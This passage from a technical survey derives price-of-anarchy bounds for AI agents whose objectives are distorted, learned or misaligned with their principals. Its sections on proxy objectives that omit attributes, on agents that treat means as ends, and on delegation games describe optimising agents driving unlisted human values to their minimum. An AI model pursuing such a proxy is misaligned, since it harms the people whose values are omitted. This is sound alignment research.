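as long as (1 + δ)μ is less than 1. The same bound holds if agents also underestimate costs, with 1 + δ replaced by the ratio of the highest to the lowest value of Ĉᵢ/Cᵢ. An agent that halves every cost still makes the right choices.

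For atomic congestion games with costs of the form ax + b, the usual constants are λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. They are the best choice for accurate agents, but other pairs give tighter bounds when errors are large. The pair λ = 11/5 and μ = 1/5 also satisfies the smoothness condition and gives a tighter bound than the usual constants once δ exceeds 1/3. At δ = 2, the usual constants give no bound, while λ = 19/7 and μ = 1/7 give a bound of 14.25.

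| Largest overestimate δ | Bound with λ = 5/3, μ = 1/3 | Bound with the best λ and μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.71 |
| 2 | none | 14.25 |

The three-player game from the section on smoothness reaches the bound for δ = 0.1 if each u resource costs 0.7 per user and each v resource costs 1.2 per user. When all three players take the short option, each has a cost of 1.9. When all take the long option, each has a cost of 0.7 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 5.5. A player who switched to the short option alone would have a cost of 1.4 + 3.6 = 5, so a player who estimates costs accurately would switch. A player who overestimates the cost of the short option by 10 per cent expects it to be 5.5 and has no reason to switch. The group can therefore remain at 5.5/1.9 = 2.89 times the optimal cost.

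The corresponding guarantee for welfare is more robust. If agents overestimate their payoffs by at most a fraction δ, the same steps show that welfare is at least λ/(1 + δ + μ) of the best possible. In valid utility games this bound is 1/(2 + δ), which falls from 0.5 at δ = 0 to 0.48 at δ = 0.1 and 0.4 at δ = 0.5.

Errors also matter less when agents clearly prefer their current actions. Suppose that switching each agent alone to its action in the optimum would raise the agents' combined perceived cost by a share S. Hill and colleagues credit the earlier bound for such agents, λ/(1 − μ + S), to Seaton and Brown's *On the intrinsic fragility of the price of anarchy* (2023). Adapting the argument to distorted costs gives a bound of (1 + δ)λ/(1 + S − (1 + δ)μ). At S = δ this equals λ/(1 − μ), the bound for accurate agents, so a margin S as large as the error δ cancels the error's effect. Measuring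 S requires knowing the optimum, which limits its use as a practical test.

Unlike Seaton and Brown's result, Hill and colleagues' linear program covers tolls, which are designed to make agents act on costs the planner does not count. They ran it for eight agents with cubic delays, once without tolls and once with each of three kinds of toll. In all four cases, the bound on the price of anarchy fell as the margin grew.

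### When agents share a distortion

The derivation above lets each agent misjudge each of its options differently. The guarantee can be better if all agents misjudge every road or server in the same way. Meir and Parkes study this case for nonatomic drivers. They define the biased price of anarchy as the true cost of the worst equilibrium among agents who act on distorted costs, divided by the lowest possible true cost.

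Let c(x) be the true delay on a link that carries x units of traffic, and let ĉ(x) be the delay that drivers perceive. The link is (λ, μ)-biased-smooth if, for all amounts of traffic x and y,

c(x)·x + ĉ(x)·(y − x) ≤ λ·c(y)·y + μ·c(x)·x.

This is the refined condition of Chandan and colleagues, applied to a single link. If drivers perceive delays correctly, the left side is c(x)·y, as in the original condition.

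To prove a bound, let x be the equilibrium traffic on each link and y the optimal traffic. At equilibrium, every driver takes a route with the lowest perceived delay, so if those delays stayed fixed, switching to the optimal traffic could not lower the total perceived delay. The terms ĉ(x)·(y − x) therefore sum to at least zero, so the left sides sum to at least the true equilibrium cost. The bound λ/(1 − μ) follows as before. Meir and Parkes credit this theorem to Bonifaci and colleagues, who studied tolls.

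Even if the true delays and the perceived delays are each smooth, the usual bound can fail when drivers act on the perceived ones. Suppose that the short road in Pigou's example takes 0.2x hours, but every driver plans as if it carried ten times its actual traffic and so perceives 2x hours. The long road takes an hour. Half the drivers then take each road, for a true average of 0.55 hours. If everyone took the short road, the trip would last 0.2 hours, so the ratio is 2.75. With accurate drivers, the ratio could not exceed 4/3 under either set of delays, and the loss here comes from the mismatch between the two.

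Meir and Parkes call drivers who overestimate traffic pessimistic. If drivers imagine α times the actual traffic and delays have the form ax + b, the biased price of anarchy is at most 4/(4α − α²) for α up to 2, and at most α²/(4α − 4) beyond that. The bound falls from 1.33 for accurate drivers to exactly 1 at α = 2, where drivers perceive a delay of 2ax + b, which is what an extra driver adds to total travel time. It returns to 1.33 when drivers imagine four times the actual traffic, and reaches 2.78 at ten times. A distortion can therefore correct for selfishness, and removing it could make the outcome worse.

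Meir and Parkes's constants imply that if drivers overestimate delays by a factor of at most p and underestimate them by a factor of at most q, the biased price of anarchy is at most pq times the usual bound. For delays of the form ax + b, the resulting bound is 1.47 when drivers overestimate by up to 10 per cent, 2 when they overestimate by up to 50 per cent, and 4 when they perceive up to three times the true delay. The earlier derivation would give 1.52, 2.4 and 12 for the same errors, because it also multiplies μ by the error.

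### Average bias and largest bias

When drivers have different distortions, the average distortion can matter more than the extremes, but only on simple networks. Meir and Parkes's externality theorem shows that others can do only limited harm to any group on a series-parallel network where everyone can use the same routes. Each group's cost then depends on its own distortion, and each group affects the total in proportion to its size.

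Suppose 99 per cent of drivers on such a network judge traffic accurately and 1 per cent perceive ten times the actual traffic. With delays of the form ax + b, the accurate drivers contribute at most 0.99 × 4/3 = 1.32 times the optimal total. The pessimists contribute at most 0.01 × (16/3) × 2.78 ≈ 0.15 times that total, where 16/3 is a constant from the proof. The biased price of anarchy is therefore at most 1.47.

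Meir and Parkes give a different bound for arbitrary networks, which depends on the largest bias. For delays of the form ax + b, the bound is 2(pq)², where p and q are the largest factors by which any driver overestimates or underestimates a delay. If some drivers imagine ten times the traffic, the bound is 2 × 10² = 200, however few they are.

The second bound is better when everyone is slightly wrong. If all drivers overestimate delays by up to 10 per cent, each in their own way, the second bound is 2 × 1.1² = 2.42, whereas the bound based on the average is 7.8 because of its large constant. On more complex networks, the average bound also rises in proportion to the serial-parallel width. Meir and Parkes give examples in which a group's cost grows in proportion to both this width and the size of its bias. They leave open whether a similar group-by-group analysis is possible for atomic agents.

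### Agents that never settle

Agents with slightly different versions of a common goal may not reach an equilibrium by repeatedly playing best responses. If they all had the same objective, each best response would raise it or leave it unchanged, so the agents could not cycle through different values of it. When their versions differ, a change that raises one agent's objective can lower another's, and the other agent then responds.

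Wesley and Brown describe a problem with three agents and two areas in which missing information keeps the agents from settling. Suppose A can see only B, B can see only C, and C can see only A. Each agent treats the one it cannot see as absent, so it wants to be in a different area from the agent it can see. With only two areas, the three cannot all manage this at once, so at least one always wants to move. The cycling can be harmless, because once the agents cover both areas, each move leaves both covered and welfare stays at its maximum.

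*Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2024) studies how much welfare can be guaranteed when agents cycle through outcomes without settling on one. At each step of the model, which runs indefinitely, a randomly chosen agent plays its best response. The agents eventually enter a sink equilibrium, a set of outcomes that they cycle through and never leave. The quality of a sink equilibrium is its long-run average welfare as a share of the optimum.

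They prove that smoothness alone guarantees nothing here. A variant of their example has two agents with three actions each. Each cell shows the welfare, with the payoffs of agents 1 and 2 in brackets.

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | 1 (0, 0) | 0.75 (0, 0.5) | 0 (0, −1) |
| Agent 1: action 2 | 0.75 (0.5, 0) | 0 (1, −2) | 0 (−2, 1) |
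| Agent 1: action 3 | 0 (−1, 0) | 0 (−2, 1) | 0 (1, −2) |

The game satisfies the refined smoothness condition for welfare with λ = μ = 1, so every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimal welfare. But from any starting point, best responses lead the agents to the four outcomes at the bottom right, where welfare is zero, and the agents then cycle among them forever.

Each agent earns −0.5 on average in the cycle, but would have earned 0 by always playing action 1. The smoothness proof assumes that each agent does at least as well as it would by playing its part of the optimum. An agent that responds only to the current outcome may never detect that it is doing worse than this.

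Letting agents pick at random any action that is no worse for them, instead of the best one, helps a little. Konda and colleagues show that every sink then contains at least one outcome that meets the usual guarantee. In the table, agent 2 could escape a payoff of −2 by returning to action 1, which would raise welfare to 0.75. The result does not guarantee how often the agents visit such an outcome.

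### Errors in proportion to total welfare

To obtain a guarantee for the average, Konda and colleagues assume that every agent's objective Uᵢ is close to total welfare W. A game is β-misaligned if, for every agent and every outcome,

|Uᵢ(s) − W(s)| ≤ β·W(s).

Let λ and μ be the refined smoothness constants when every agent's objective is exactly W. If each agent always has a single best response, every sink equilibrium of a β-misaligned game with n agents achieves at least a share

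(λ − 4βn)/(1 + μ)

of the best welfare, or zero if this is negative. The proof runs as follows:

1. The agents stay in the sink forever, so their best responses neither raise nor lower welfare on average.
2. Agent i's best response looks at least as good to it as oᵢ. Since it misjudges each of these outcomes by at most β·W(o), its best response leaves welfare no lower than W(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − 2β·W(o).
3. Adding this up over n agents and applying smoothness gives the bound, with 2βn in place of 4βn.

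Konda and colleagues get 4βn because they also convert the welfare of the current outcome into the agent's objective and back, which adds two unnecessary errors.

One example applies the theorem to agents that monitor an ecological region. Welfare has the same form as for the drones, but each agent has its own noisy estimates of the areas' values. Here λ = μ = 1, so the guarantee is (1 − 4nβ)/2, where n is the number of agents and β is the error in their estimates. With an error of 1 per cent, the guarantee is 0.3 for ten agents and zero for 25, compared with 0.5 for accurate agents. The guarantee is positive only if the error is below 1/(4n), and this limit is inversely proportional to the number of agents.

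The noise must be even smaller, because Konda and colleagues estimate β by adding the percentage errors for all the areas. With ten agents, ten areas and unbiased normal errors, the guarantee is positive only if the standard deviation is below about 0.3 per cent of each area's value. This is stricter than necessary, because the percentage error in a sum of positive values is never more than the largest percentage error among those values.

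A second version of the theorem limits the ratio of Uᵢ to W instead of the difference, to between 1 − β and 1/(1 − β). For the monitoring problem, the proof gives a guarantee of

1/(2 + n·[1/(1 − β)² − 1]).

Any game that is β-misaligned in the first sense also meets this condition, so with 25 agents and a 1 per cent error, the guarantee is 0.4 rather than zero. The guarantee still falls towards zero as agents are added.

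Konda and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative, since they assume the worst possible error at every outcome. But the loss from small errors can indeed grow with the number of agents. Suppose one agent always covers an area worth 100, and each of a thousand others can stay idle or cover its own area worth 1. The optimal welfare is 1,100. When all thousand are idle, welfare is 100, and any one of them could raise it to 101. An agent that overestimates the 100 by 0.5 per cent and underestimates the 101 by 0.5 per cent compares 100.5 with 100.495, so it stays idle. If all thousand make this error, welfare stays at 1/11 of the optimum, close to the 0.083 that the ratio version of the theorem guarantees.

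An error of 0.5 per cent of total welfare is half as large as one agent's contribution. If each agent's objective were its marginal contribution, with an error of 0.5 per cent of that contribution, every agent would choose to work. Designers who give many agents a learned estimate of total welfare should therefore compare its error with the effect of a single agent's action. An estimate that is accurate overall could still have errors larger than any agent's contribution.

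### Objectives that leave something out

All these guarantees require the agents' objectives to be close to true human welfare in every outcome. An objective that is accurate in ordinary conditions may not be enough, because an agent that optimises it can move to outcomes where the objective is wrong.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a single agent that can improve some attributes of the world only by worsening others. People value all the attributes, but the agent's proxy objective includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final outcome, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

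One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose these two start at 3 and the others at 6.4, for a total of 18.8, and no level can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four levels are 5, so someone who tested the system early would find that it made people better off. The total then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

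The loss is limited here only because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero; without such a floor, it can be unlimited. Suppose people value x + y, resources limit x and y to eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and the agent maximises x alone. The best total is 0, at x = y = 0. The agent will still lower y from −10 to −20, even though this raises x only from 0.69312 to 0.69315 and reduces the total by nearly 10.

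Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an exact condition for this, which is that for every level of utility, the possible outcomes at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must become either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, for any proxy that omits an attribute, the agent ends up below any chosen level of utility if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. There is only one agent, so none of the loss comes from conflict or poor coordination.

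The navigation agents that ignored fuel and wear have a similar defect. On an almost empty short road, the true cost is many times the perceived travel time, so no finite δ describes their error. The earlier bound of 1 + c for these agents is useful only to someone who knows the omitted cost c.

A proxy can also be badly wrong without omitting anything. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study agents that place intrinsic value on something people want only as a means. Their example has a neutral state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward. The agent has to pass through the means to reach the end, and then returns to the neutral state, where it usually waits a long time.

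Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average, the means and the end take one step each, and the end is worth 1,000. An agent that repeats the full cycle earns (1,000 − 1)/102, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose also that the proxy gives the means a reward of 50 and is otherwise correct. Under the proxy, the full cycle earns about 10.3 per step, but staying at the means earns 50. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average, even though the proxy is wrong about only one state, by about 5 per cent of the reward for the end.

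Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends has this result if the end is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They also show how the confusion can arise when a system learns rewards from human choices. A common method assumes that people compare short sequences of events only by the rewards within them. If people also consider where each sequence leads, the method can learn the long-term value of each state instead of its immediate reward. In their model, this happens even with unlimited data.

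The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an agent can easily stay in unrewarding states that lead to them. They acknowledge that their exact definition of confusion is probably too narrow for real systems.

### Keeping agents where their objectives are accurate

One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to require the agent to leave the attributes omitted from the proxy unchanged. If the proxy values the other attributes correctly, it is then accurate for every outcome the agent can reach, so increasing the proxy's value makes people better off. This is difficult because the agent has to avoid changing things that nobody has listed.

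The other remedy is to update the proxy as conditions change. In the content example, the proxy is useful until all four levels reach 5, when people could replace it or stop the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates lead to steady improvement if the proxy always contains the attributes that people currently value most relative to their resource cost. The result also requires that the agent change the world slowly relative to how often the proxy is updated, and that it not lower an omitted attribute without using the freed resources for the proxy. If the agent can waste resources freely, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to turn it off immediately.

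Both remedies assume a single agent. When several agents share an environment, one agent can leave the omitted attributes alone while another changes them. The limit on speed would also have to apply to the agents' combined effect, since many slow agents can change the world quickly together.

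## Separating failures of control from failures of cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues study both failures of control, between an agent and its principal, and failures of cooperation, between agents. They use delegation games, in which each principal has one agent, only the agents act, and every outcome gives each agent and each principal a separate payoff. Their main theorem bounds the principals' loss by a sum of terms for the different failures. Price of anarchy results can help bound only some of these terms.

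### Two cars and two passengers

In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). A car gets 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront road, minus a congestion penalty of 3 and 2 respectively if both cars choose the same road. The passengers have their own preferences.

| Car 1, car 2 | Payoffs of cars 1 and 2 | Payoffs of passengers 1 and 2 |
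|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car gets more on the autobahn whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium puts both cars there. Their average payoff is then 3, and it would be 4 if they took different roads. (Sourbut and colleagues define welfare as the average payoff rather than the sum, which makes no difference to ratios.)

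The passengers lose more. They average 2.5 at this equilibrium, but 5 if car 1 takes the beachfront and car 2 the autobahn. Both passengers like that outcome best, so only the cars are in conflict over the autobahn.

Suppose an engineer can give the cars their passengers' objectives, make the cars maximise their joint payoff, or do both. The table shows the passengers' average payoff in the worst outcome that could result.

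| | Cars keep their own objectives | Cars have the passengers' objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Each car acts for itself | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cars maximise their joint payoff | 3 | 5 |

Cars that have their passengers' objectives but don't cooperate could still get stuck with car 1 on the autobahn and car 2 on the beachfront, since neither passenger would gain if one car switched alone. Cars that cooperate but keep their own objectives might choose the same outcome, because they are indifferent about which of them gets the autobahn. Fixing only the objectives or only the cooperation guarantees the passengers just 0.5 more, while fixing both guarantees them 2.5 more.

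### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues split both control and cooperation into alignment, which concerns what the players want, and capability, which concerns how well they pursue it. To compare what two players want, they put the payoffs on a common scale, since the zero and unit of each player's payoffs are arbitrary. In the car example, they subtract the midpoint of each player's payoffs and divide by half the range, so the results run from −1 to 1. Let ũᵢ and ṽᵢ be the rescaled payoffs of agent i and its principal, and let mᵢ and Mᵢ be the half-ranges of their original payoffs. The half-range is 3 for each car, 1 for passenger 1 and 3 for passenger 2.

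- Individual alignment is IAᵢ = 1 − ½·maxₛ |ũᵢ(s) − ṽᵢ(s)|. It is 1 if the agent and its principal have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. Car 1 scores 1/3 and car 2 scores 5/6.
- Individual capability is ICᵢ = 1 − εᵢ. Given what the others do, the agent gets a fraction 1 − εᵢ of the way from its worst available payoff to its best.
- Collective alignment is CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ/Σⱼmⱼ)·maxₛ |ũᵢ(s) − μ(s)|, where μ is the average of the agents' rescaled payoffs, weighted by mᵢ. It is 1 if all agents have the same preferences. The cars score 1/3.
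- Collective capability, CC, is the share of the loss from selfish behaviour that the agents manage to avoid.

The last measure builds on the price of anarchy. Let W* be the agents' highest possible average payoff, W₀ the average at their worst Nash equilibrium, and W_ε the average at the worst outcome in which each agent falls short of its best response by at most εᵢ. Agents with collective capability CC achieve at least

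W_ε + CC·(W* − W₀).

The price of anarchy for welfare compares W₀ with W* as a ratio, while this measure uses their difference. It does not matter whether the agents recover the loss through communication, commitments or shared norms. For cars that make no mistakes, the guaranteed average is 3 if CC = 0, 3.5 if CC = 0.5 and 4 if CC = 1.

The agents' welfare can be a poor guide to their principals' welfare. If car 1 always takes the autobahn and car 2 tosses a coin, the cars average 3.5 and the passengers 2.75. If car 1 always takes the beachfront and car 2 takes the autobahn seven times out of eight, the cars again average 3.5, but the passengers average 4.56.

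### A bound on the principals' loss

Let V(s) be the principals' average payoff and V* its highest possible value. For the distance measure above, the theorem of Sourbut and colleagues is

V* − V(s) ≤ (4/n)·Σᵢ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r·[(W₀ − W_ε) + (1 − CC)(W* − W₀)] + R(s),

where n is the number of principals and r lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios Mᵢ/mᵢ. The first term is the loss from misaligned agents. Inside the square brackets, W₀ − W_ε is the loss from individual mistakes and the other part is the loss from poor cooperation. R(s) is a calibration term, which arises when the agents as a group give some principals more weight than others.

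The proof has three steps:

1. Write the principals' loss as the difference between their payoffs at their best outcome and at s. Replace each principal's rescaled payoff with its agent's at both outcomes. Each replacement changes the payoff by at most 2(1 − IAᵢ), which gives the first term.
2. The rest is an average of the agents' own losses, in which agent i has weight Mᵢ/mᵢ. Replace all these weights with r, and let R(s) stand for the resulting error.
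3. The agents' average loss is now at most W* − W(s), where W(s) is their average payoff at s. The definition of collective capability limits this to the expression in square brackets.

Calibration matters even if every agent has its principal's preferences. Suppose plan X is worth 4 to principal 1 and nothing to principal 2, while plan Y is worth 3 to each. Agent 1 multiplies its principal's payoffs by ten, which leaves its preferences unchanged. The agents' payoffs then total 40 under X and 33 under Y, so perfectly cooperative agents choose X, and the principals get a total of 4 instead of 6. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such agents always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where no principal could do better without another doing worse. Their proof that the agents reach the highest total for the principals assumes that the ratios Mᵢ/mᵢ are equal.

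For the two cars on the autobahn, with r = 2/3, the alignment term is 2.33 and the cooperation and calibration terms are 0.67 each, so the bound is 3.67. The passengers' true loss is 2.5. Even in the worst outcome, with both cars on the beachfront, they would lose only 3.5, so the bound excludes no outcome in this example.

The theorem bounds a difference rather than a ratio because a ratio depends on that arbitrary zero. Adding 100 to every car's payoff would not change any car's behaviour, but it would change the ratio of best to equilibrium welfare from 4/3 to 104/103, while the difference would still be 1. The multiplicative bounds for distorted objectives avoid this problem only because they assume costs with a meaningful zero. A difference still depends on the units, so the theorem needs the same common scale as the usual bounds on total welfare.

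A price of anarchy theorem can supply part of this bound. If every equilibrium of the agents' game achieves at least a share ρ of their best welfare, then W* − W₀ is at most (1 − ρ)·W*. For example, this difference is at most half of W* in a valid utility game whose payoffs add up to welfare. But the theorem doesn't limit the alignment and calibration terms, because it concerns only the agents' payoffs.

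### Large losses despite high scores

Perfect control does not prevent a large loss. Suppose that two agents, each perfectly aligned with its principal, play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 0. Both agents defect, so each principal gets 0.98 less than under mutual cooperation, on a scale where payoffs range from 0 to 1.

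Even almost identical preferences may not prevent a large loss. Sourbut and colleagues use the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim a whole number of dollars, say from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2. The two payoffs never differ by more than 4, so collective alignment is 0.96. Yet each player gains by claiming one dollar less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. They each get 2 instead of 100, a loss of 97 per cent of the range of possible payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues prove that as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment and the proportional loss both approach 1.

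Altruism helps here only if the players also coordinate. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of at least 1/3, both claiming $100 becomes an equilibrium, since undercutting by $1 gains a player $1 and costs the other $3. But both claiming $2 remains an equilibrium at every weight up to 1.

Small mistakes can also compound. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, for any permitted size of mistake, there is a game in which flawless agents reach the ideal outcome but slightly flawed ones may come close to the worst. Suppose two agents each choose a good plan, a bad plan or idleness. If both choose the good plan, each gets 1. An agent that chooses the good plan alone gets 0.01, two agents that both choose the bad plan get 0.0095 each, and every other payoff is 0. The good plan is always the best response, so both choosing it is the only equilibrium. But if both choose the bad plan, each still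 gets 95 per cent of what it could get by switching alone. An individual capability of 0.95 therefore allows a loss of 99 per cent, because each agent's mistake reduces what the other can achieve.

Games with more structure can be much less fragile. In a valid utility game, agents whose individual capability is at least 1 − ε get at least 1 − ε times what they would get by switching to their part of the optimum. The smoothness argument then guarantees at least (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) of the best welfare. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.47, compared with 0.5 for agents that make no mistakes.

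Better cooperation between agents can even hurt people. Suppose the agents in the prisoner's dilemma above have exactly the wrong objectives, so that each principal gets 1 minus its agent's payoff. Each principal then gets 0.99 if both agents defect, but only 0.01 if both cooperate. Raising collective capability lowers the theorem's bound, but the alignment term is so large here that the bound can't be used to predict the principals' welfare. Developers therefore need some assurance about agents' objectives before they improve the agents' ability to make deals with one another.

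### Random games and estimates from data

Sourbut and colleagues tested their bounds on random games with about ten outcomes. They held three measures at 0.9, varied the fourth, and generated 25 games for each value. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Imperfect collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when conditions were otherwise ideal. The same relationships held in larger games, with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds were looser. The bounds were also looser when the fixed measures were lower.

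An individual alignment score of 0.9 requires a correlation of 0.98 between the agent's and the principal's payoffs across outcomes. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtracted each player's mean payoff and used Euclidean distance, so individual alignment is 1 − ½·√(2 − 2c), where c is that correlation. An agent whose payoffs are uncorrelated with its principal's scores 0.29.

This distance measure also helps explain why the bounds loosen. Mᵢ is now the length of the principal's payoff vector, and if everyone's alignment is 0.9, the bound grows by 0.4 times the average Mᵢ. With normally distributed payoffs, the gap between a principal's best and worst outcomes is typically about Mᵢ when there are ten outcomes, but only about 0.2·Mᵢ when there are a thousand, so in the larger games the alignment term alone exceeds any loss the principals could suffer. Real agents face far more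 than a thousand possible outcomes, so a useful bound of this kind would need either almost perfect alignment or a measure that focuses on the outcomes that matter.

The bound is sometimes tighter. In a separate simulation of 100,000 games, the largest losses came close to it. In some of these games, principals lost welfare purely because of poor calibration.

Using the theorem in practice requires estimating the measures from observed behaviour. Sourbut and colleagues tried this on 100 random games with between ten and 10,000 outcomes. Given samples of both the agents' and the principals' payoffs, they could estimate alignment far more accurately than capability. Capability is harder to estimate because it depends on alternatives that the agents may never choose. Their method requires nonnegative payoffs and observations of the agents acting both alone and together. Even with unlimited data,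 it gives only an upper limit on each capability. A safety guarantee would need a lower limit, since overestimating capability makes the bound on the loss too small. The alignment estimates also assume that someone can observe an AI agent's payoffs, but in practice they would have to infer them from its behaviour.

### When people choose their agents strategically

Delegation games take the agents as given, and the principals make no choices. But in practice principals choose which agents to deploy and what to tell them, and the best choice may depend on what other principals choose. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) models this choice as a game among the principals.

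In one of their examples, two parties use AI agents to bargain over a contract. Each picks a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and party 2 can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Stronger models and the tool both increase the value of the deal, but the tool also shifts bargaining power towards party 2. The only equilibrium is for both parties to use cheap models and for party 2 to add the tool. Each then gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If both used strong models without the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, so both would be better off.

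A platform that banned the tool would raise the total to 8.47, the highest available, although party 2's payoff would fall from 3.90 to 3.85. The price of anarchy in this choice of agents is 8.47/7.80, or about 1.09. An analysis that took the deployed agents as given would miss this loss, even if those agents served their principals perfectly.

The loss can be much larger when the parties have to agree on something. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, each party chooses whether its agent will negotiate in free-form language or in a structured format. Party 1 prefers free-form language and party 2 prefers the structured format. If both choose the same format, the party that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3; otherwise each gets −2. In the mixed equilibrium, the parties often choose different formats, and their expected total is 11/6, or 23 per cent of the best possible total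 of 8. A mediator can prevent this by promising a bonus of 8 to any party that chooses free-form language when the other does not. Free-form language is then the better choice for each party whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay.

Principals may also misalign their own agents on purpose, which economists have long studied as strategic delegation. According to *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019), theory predicts that principals will make their agents more cooperative than themselves when the players' actions are strategic complements, meaning that each player wants to do more when the other does more. It predicts more competitive agents when the actions are strategic substitutes, meaning that each player wants to do less when the other does more.

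Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities they sell. If each firm's agent maximises profit, each firm sells 1/3 and earns 0.111. If firm 1 instead tells its agent to maximise profit plus a bonus of 1/4 per unit sold, that agent sells 1/2 and firm 2's agent cuts its sales to 1/4 in response. Firm 1 now earns 0.125 and firm 2 only 0.063. But firm 2 has the same incentive, and when both firms choose their bonuses strategically, each sets a bonus of 1/5, sells 2/5 and earns 0.08, less than if neither had distorted its agent's objective.

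But buyers benefit, since the price falls from 1/3 to 1/5. Welfare measured as profits plus buyers' gains rises from 0.444 to 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5. The theorem on delegation games would cover only the firms' loss, because the buyers have no agents in the game.

Firm 1's instruction works only if firm 2's agent reacts to it. An agent that learns from repeated play can do this without seeing the instruction, by reacting to its rival's behaviour. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) examines whether users of such agents can benefit by misreporting their own parameters to them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2022) shows that in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, users have an incentive to tell their own agents a false value for the item. An agent could therefore follow its instructions and still appear misaligned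 with its user.

Rules about which AI agents people may use can have unexpected effects. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, and finds that just offering more agents to choose from can drastically change both the equilibrium payoffs and the regulator's best policy.

Assuming one agent per principal leaves out another source of loss. In *Games Played through Agents*, Prat and Rustichini (2001) model several principals who offer payments to several agents, each of whose actions can affect every principal. They find a kind of inefficiency that does not occur with only one principal or only one agent. When a model provider's system serves many customers at once and those customers also use other systems, the situation may be closer to this case than to a delegation game.

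Finally, principals need not delegate everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that handing all decisions to an agent requires near-perfect alignment, even if the agent is transparent and reasons by the rules of probability. A principal who keeps the decisions where the agent's objective is least reliable could avoid some of the losses that are unavoidable in a delegation game.

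## Guarantees for agents that learn

Most of the bounds so far describe agents at an equilibrium, but software agents often learn by trial and error and may never reach one. Smoothness still limits their average welfare loss over all rounds of play, even if they cycle or behave erratically, as long as each agent has low regret. An agent has low regret if, over time, it does almost as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. The bound is weak when regret stays high, which can happen with standard learning methods.

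### From regret to welfare

Suppose that agents play the same game for T rounds, and let sᵗ be the outcome in round t. Agent i's average regret is

Rᵢ = (1/T)·Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) − minₐ (1/T)·Σₜ Cᵢ(a, sᵗ₋ᵢ),

where the minimum is over agent i's fixed actions a. In any round,

C(sᵗ) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵗ) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, sᵗ₋ᵢ) + Σᵢ [Cᵢ(sᵗ) − Cᵢ(oᵢ, sᵗ₋ᵢ)].

Smoothness limits the first sum on the right to λ·C(o) + μ·C(sᵗ). The bracket is what agent i would have saved in that round by playing its part of the optimum. This can be large in some rounds, but its average over all rounds is at most Rᵢ, because oᵢ is one of the fixed actions in the minimum. Averaging over the rounds and rearranging gives

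average cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ)·C(o) + (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/(1 − μ).

In the three-player congestion game from the section on smoothness, the optimal cost is 6, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3. If each player has an average regret of 0.2, the average total cost is at most 2.5 × 6 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 15.9, or 2.65 times the optimum. Players can reach this regret with multiplicative weights, a standard method that gradually shifts probability towards the actions that have cost least so far. A player's cost in this game is always between 2 and 6, so if the step size is well chosen and the player sees what both options cost after each round, the method's expected average regret over T rounds is at most 4·√(ln 2/(2T)). This bound falls below 0.2 after 139 rounds.

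Blum and colleagues introduced the term "price of total anarchy" in 2008 for the worst ratio when agents have vanishing regret. They argued that low regret is a more realistic assumption than equilibrium, because simple algorithms achieve it using only local information. They proved that this ratio equals the ordinary price of anarchy both in the valid utility games discussed earlier and in congestion games with costs of the form ax + b. Chen and colleagues extended the derivation to partly altruistic agents, whose regret includes the share of the total cost that they care about.

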